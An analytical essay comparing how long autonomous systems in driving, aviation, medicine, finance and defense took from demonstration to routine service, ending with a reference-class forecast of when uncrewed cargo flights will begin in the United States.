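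The dates of permits and launches are mostly reliable to within a year, but the dates of demonstrations depend on judgment. Counting the airliners' lag from the automatic Atlantic crossing of 1947 makes it 73 years longer. Share trading's lag falls from thirteen years to zero if Peterffy's profitable machine already counted as routine service. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Autonomy*, criticizes writers on regulation for paying little attention to what "autonomy" means. The definition matters for Phalanx, whose lag depends on whether a sailor with a few seconds to intervene counts as standing by.

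Some systems, including the Harpy, camera-guided attack drones and language-model trading agents, are missing because nobody can date their demonstrations. ChestLink, which reports normal X-rays, won European approval a year before the Danish study that tested it, so its lag would be negative. Leaving out systems launched before they were publicly proven makes the typical lag look longer than it was.

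In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021), Missy Cummings, the engineer who criticized Waymo's reliance on remote staff, proposes a stricter test of what counts as a demonstration. She uses NASA's nine-level scale of technology readiness, on which a level 6 prototype has worked in a "relevant" environment and a level 7 prototype has worked in a realistic one. Confusing the two levels is expensive. Government auditors she cites examined military programs that had done so and found that 60 percent of the cost growth came after production began.

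Cummings placed driverless cars at readiness level 6, partly because they couldn't cope with snow or heavy rain. By then Waymo had been carrying the public around Phoenix for about half a year. Her rating was right for a car that has to drive in all weather, but not for a taxi in Phoenix. A readiness level, like a claim of Level 4 driving, therefore means little without an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to work. The mock town used in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge probably wouldn't count as realistic on her scale either, and measuring the cars' lag from a later date would shorten it.

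### Eight features that seem to set the pace

| Feature | Driverless taxis | Airliners | Eye screening | Share trading | Phalanx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost of an error | Passengers, other road users | Passengers and crew | The patient | Mostly the firm | The crew, or whoever it hits by mistake |
| Can anyone undo the error? | No | No | Usually, at a later exam | Sometimes | No |
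| Safe way to stop | Stop or pull over | Land, perhaps hours away | Refer the patient | Stop sending orders | None while a missile is coming |
| Speed of feedback | Fast for small errors, years for deaths | Years | Months or years | Seconds | Instant, but attacks are rare |
| Approval before use | Yes in California, hardly any in Arizona | Yes | Yes | Not for each program | Yes, from the buyer |
| Who is liable | The operator | Airline and manufacturer | The maker, by contract | The firm | The state, if anyone |
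| New hardware for each copy | A car | An aircraft or a refit | A camera | No | A gun |
| An opponent trying to cause failure | Rarely | Rarely | No | Other traders | The enemy |

Finance and medicine differ in who is harmed by an AI's mistakes. Knight Capital bore most of the losses from its own router's errors, but when Doctronic's AI renews a prescription at the wrong dose, the patient is harmed. Regulators can largely trust a firm to protect its own money and have less reason to trust it with other people's health.

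It also matters whether anyone can correct an error in time. A specialist can correct IDx-DR's false alarms, but nobody could undo the Patriot batteries' attacks on friendly aircraft.

Waymo's service shows the value of a safe way to stop. The company offered freeway rides in California much later than rides on city streets, and lost permission for freeway rides after about a year. A car that can't handle a situation can usually stop on a city street, though it may annoy people. Stopping on a freeway can cause a crash. Higher speeds also make any freeway collision worse, so the difficulty of stopping safely only partly explains the difference.

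A trading firm sees the results of its program's orders at once, while the Swedish trial of AI in breast screening took four years after enrollment to produce results on cancers diagnosed between screenings. In that time, a trading firm could have rewritten its software hundreds of times.

Delivery drones give the clearest comparison of approval rules, because the technology was much the same in Rwanda and the United States. Rwanda had routine deliveries seven years before the FAA began approving similar flights. Regulators seldom design approval rules from scratch for autonomous machines. Where they already require approval for ordinary aircraft or medical devices, they generally require it for autonomous ones too, whether or not that requirement suits them.

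Liability seems to affect adoption less than lawyers might expect. Few clinics use IDx-DR, even though its maker accepts liability. Robinhood's customers quickly opened accounts for AI agents, although it is unclear who would pay for a bad trade. Clear liability may reassure doctors and hospitals more than it does people trading their own savings.

Hardware better explains IDx-DR's slow spread. A clinic has to buy a camera to use it, while hospitals could switch on Epic's unreliable sepsis warnings without buying any equipment.

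An opponent can speed up the adoption of autonomy. Jamming pushed Ukrainian companies to automate the last part of their drones' flights, whereas Zipline's staff can keep supervising its drones by radio because nobody jams them. But opponents also change tactics, so past test results are a poor guide to future reliability.

The breadth of a task predicts the short lags about as well as the eight features do, and it is a simpler explanation. Cummings ranks tasks by how much uncertainty they involve, from automatic skills such as staying in lane, through following rules, to expert judgment in a confusing situation. She expected machine learning to do well only near the bottom. Phalanx, eye screening and drones on fixed routes rank low, while driving a taxi or commanding an airliner involves every level. Breadth is hard to separate from the features, because a narrow system can often hand a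 difficult case to somebody else, which gives it a safe way to stop.

### Scoring the five claims

The arguments of Karpathy and of Narayanan and Kapoor gave five claims to test outside driving.

| Claim | Cars | Aviation | Medicine | Finance | Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration comes a decade or more before routine service | Yes | Airliners perhaps, drones no | No | Disputed | No |
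| Each nine of reliability costs about the same | Not in miles | No data | No data | No data | No data |
| Safety slows learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Regulators set the pace | Trucks yes, taxis no | Yes | No | At first | No |
| Assistance comes long before replacement | Yes | Yes | For whole jobs | No | Partly |

The decade-long gap between demonstration and service holds only for cars and, probably, large aircraft. Drones, eye screening, robo-advice and Phalanx all took less than five years, the cutoff for a counterexample. Eye screening is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because that figure excludes the algorithm's long development.

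Karpathy's claim about nines has the least evidence, and it fails if cost means miles. Engineers often assume that a machine's failure rate falls as a power of the distance it has covered. The formula below is from Perrone (2024), in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, by the head of a driverless-vehicle company, leaving out a factor for the severity of failures:

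failure rate = α × miles^(−β)

Here α sets the starting level and β measures how fast the developer learns. Cutting the failure rate tenfold takes 10^(1/β) times as many miles. Perrone uses values of β from 0.3 to 0.5, which give multiples of about 2,150 and 100 respectively. Waymo's published totals of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles and 79 in 271.3 million imply a β of about 0.37. At that rate, the next tenfold cut would take about 500 times the miles Waymo has driven, or about 136 billion.

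If the total mileage doubled every year, Waymo would get there in nine years. Each added nine of reliability could then take the same time as the last, though it would require far more driving, but only while the fleet kept growing exponentially. Two totals are weak evidence for a curve. Waymo also entered new cities between them, and other drivers cause many of the crashes, which better software can't entirely prevent. The idea that each nine takes the same time has some support from METR, which in mid-2025 found no field, including Tesla's self-driving, where progress was clearly slower than exponential.

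The claim that safety slows learning holds broadly, though danger matters less than whether developers are allowed to make mistakes. Mistakes with drones can kill people, but Ukrainian drone makers learned quickly from live use because the army tolerated failed attacks. Practicing on records, the approach recommended with this claim, has disappointed in medicine, where IDx-DR and Epic's sepsis model both did worse in clinics and hospitals than in earlier tests.

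Regulators determined how quickly automation advanced in aircraft and in California's driverless trucks, but not in most driverless taxis or IDx-DR. They also did so in share trading until the SEC stopped protecting manual quotes.

The last claim holds for whole jobs, such as those of airline pilots and radiologists, but not for single tasks. Peterffy's trading machine, the Harpy and IDx-DR all worked alone from the start. People also don't always keep the job. Airlines eventually eliminated the jobs of navigator and flight engineer.

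### Predictions that could turn out wrong

Anyone who picks features after seeing the outcomes can explain almost anything. Eight yes-or-no features allow 256 combinations, and the features table describes only five systems, so some feature will always separate the quick ones from the slow ones. *The Outside View's Domain*, an essay written as a Platonic dialogue, takes the objection further. One character points out that Kahneman generalized across cases almost as alike as flips of the same coin, whereas his opponent generalizes across processes that work differently inside. This objection also applies to the comparison here, which includes systems as different as a gun and an eye test.

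The best answer is to use the features to predict things that haven't happened yet:

- The US military will put a cargo plane with no pilot aboard into regular use before any American company runs scheduled civilian flights with one, because the military can approve its own aircraft. Textron is already offering the Pentagon a SkyCourier without a cockpit, according to Seck (2026), in *Cessna Cuts Cockpit Out Of SkyCourier Cargo Hauler For Uncrewed Logistics*.
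- More than a million American brokerage accounts will have AI agents by the end of 2027, because the agents need neither new hardware nor approval for each program.
- An AI will renew prescriptions in at least two states without a doctor checking each one before any passenger airline lets one pilot fly the cruise alone. A pharmacist or doctor can often correct a bad renewal, and the AI can refer a doubtful case.
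- American drone deliveries will at least double in the two years after the FAA's general rule takes effect. The proposal would replace case-by-case waivers with standing approval and, as CSIS explains, would move responsibility for training from individual pilots to the company.

The drone prediction is the most useful because it tests one feature on its own. If the rule takes effect and deliveries barely rise, then cost or weak demand was holding them back, and the contrast with Rwanda was misleading. If two of the four predictions fail, that would be a good reason to stop using the features to adjust forecasts.

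### A worked forecast: cargo flights with no pilot aboard

Suppose a freight company wants to know when scheduled cargo flights with no pilot aboard will begin in the United States. The flights must have standing FAA approval, so trials don't count. A person on the ground may supervise and give high-level commands, as long as software flies the plane.

Reliable Robotics has been predicting for six years when commercial autonomous flights will begin. In September 2019 it flew a four-seat Cessna for 15 minutes with nobody aboard. *Cessna makes history by taking off and landing with no one aboard* (Kahn, 2020) reported that chief executive Robert Rose then expected commercial autonomous deliveries within two years. In 2023 the company flew an empty Caravan for 12 minutes, within sight of observers on the ground. Rose told AIN (2023) that he expected approval of a version with a pilot aboard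 in 2024 or 2025, and of an uncrewed version a year or two after that.

In October 2026, approval of the piloted version was still 18 to 24 months away, and moving the pilot to the ground was at least three years away, according to *Reliable Robotics raises $115M and tops $1bn for self-flying planes* (Dina, 2026). In 2020, Rose had predicted a wait of two years. Three times that long has already passed, and his forecast of the remaining wait is longer than it was then.

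The technology has improved in the meantime. In September 2026 a Joby aircraft flew 3,199 miles from California to North Carolina without its safety pilot touching the controls, according to AirPro News' *Joby Aviation Completes First Autonomous US Transcontinental Flight* (2026). Daleo's *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program* (2026) reports that Reliable has also joined a three-year federal program that could allow regional cargo service before certification.

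A forecast based only on the cars would add their thirteen-year lag to the 2023 flight and give 2036. A forecaster might instead use the nine-year lag of American delivery drones, which faced the same regulator, and get 2032. Eye screening, Phalanx and the drones in Rwanda had a median lag of three years, which points to 2026.

Research on analogies favors using several classes over choosing one. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer found that a reference class of analogies did better in private-equity investment decisions than a few analogies the decision maker already knew. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) had experts list similar past cases, from which an administrator derived forecasts. On eight real conflicts, 46 percent of those forecasts were accurate, compared with 32 percent for unaided experts. The figure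 rose to 60 percent for experts who knew at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. These forecasts were about decisions, though, and dates may be harder to predict.

The research helps less with choosing the weights. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) describes the conflict Flyvbjerg faced between having enough cases and having similar ones. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) matches companies on several variables and tests the matching on company data from 1950 to 2019. Nobody can run such a test on eight kinds of autonomous system, so the weights below are judgments.

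The numbers that follow are an illustration. Let m be the typical lag in a class, and assume that about two-thirds of lags fall between half of m and twice m. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that service starts within t years of the demonstration is

F(t) = Φ(ln(t ÷ m) ÷ 0.69)

Three years have passed without a service, so the forecast has to exclude them:

chance by year t = (F(t) − F(3)) ÷ (1 − F(3))

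For the cars, m is 13, F(3) is 2 percent and F(7) is 19 percent. This gives a 17 percent chance by the end of 2030, seven years after the demonstration. The table shows the same calculation for each class and for three mixtures.

| Weight on cars / US drones / narrow systems | Chance by end of 2030 | Chance by end of 2035 | Year the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 17% | 44% | 2037 |
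| 0 / 100 / 0 | 32% | 64% | 2033 |
| 0 / 0 / 100 | 78% | 95% | 2028 |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 25% | 53% | 2035 |
| 20 / 70 / 10 | 31% | 62% | 2033 |
| 20 / 30 / 50 | 44% | 70% | 2031 |

The mixtures give less weight to classes that made service likely by now, since it hasn't started, so they aren't simple averages of the rows above them. In the last row, the narrow systems start with half the weight, which falls to 34 percent after three years without a service.

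Changing the weights moves the date when the chance reaches 50 percent by about four years, from 2031 to 2035. The features favor the row that puts 70 percent of the weight on American drones. A cargo plane needs approval from the same national regulator as a drone, but it also needs a runway to stop safely, which is a reason to keep some weight on the slower cars. The drone-heavy row gives a 31 percent chance by 2030. Counting from the 2019 flight raises that to 37 percent, so the choice of demonstration matters less than the choice of class.

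Rose's latest forecast is that uncrewed approval could come in late 2029, but the 31 percent figure makes that date look optimistic. That figure should rise if Reliable gets its piloted system approved by October 2028, as Rose expects, and fall if the piloted approval is delayed again.
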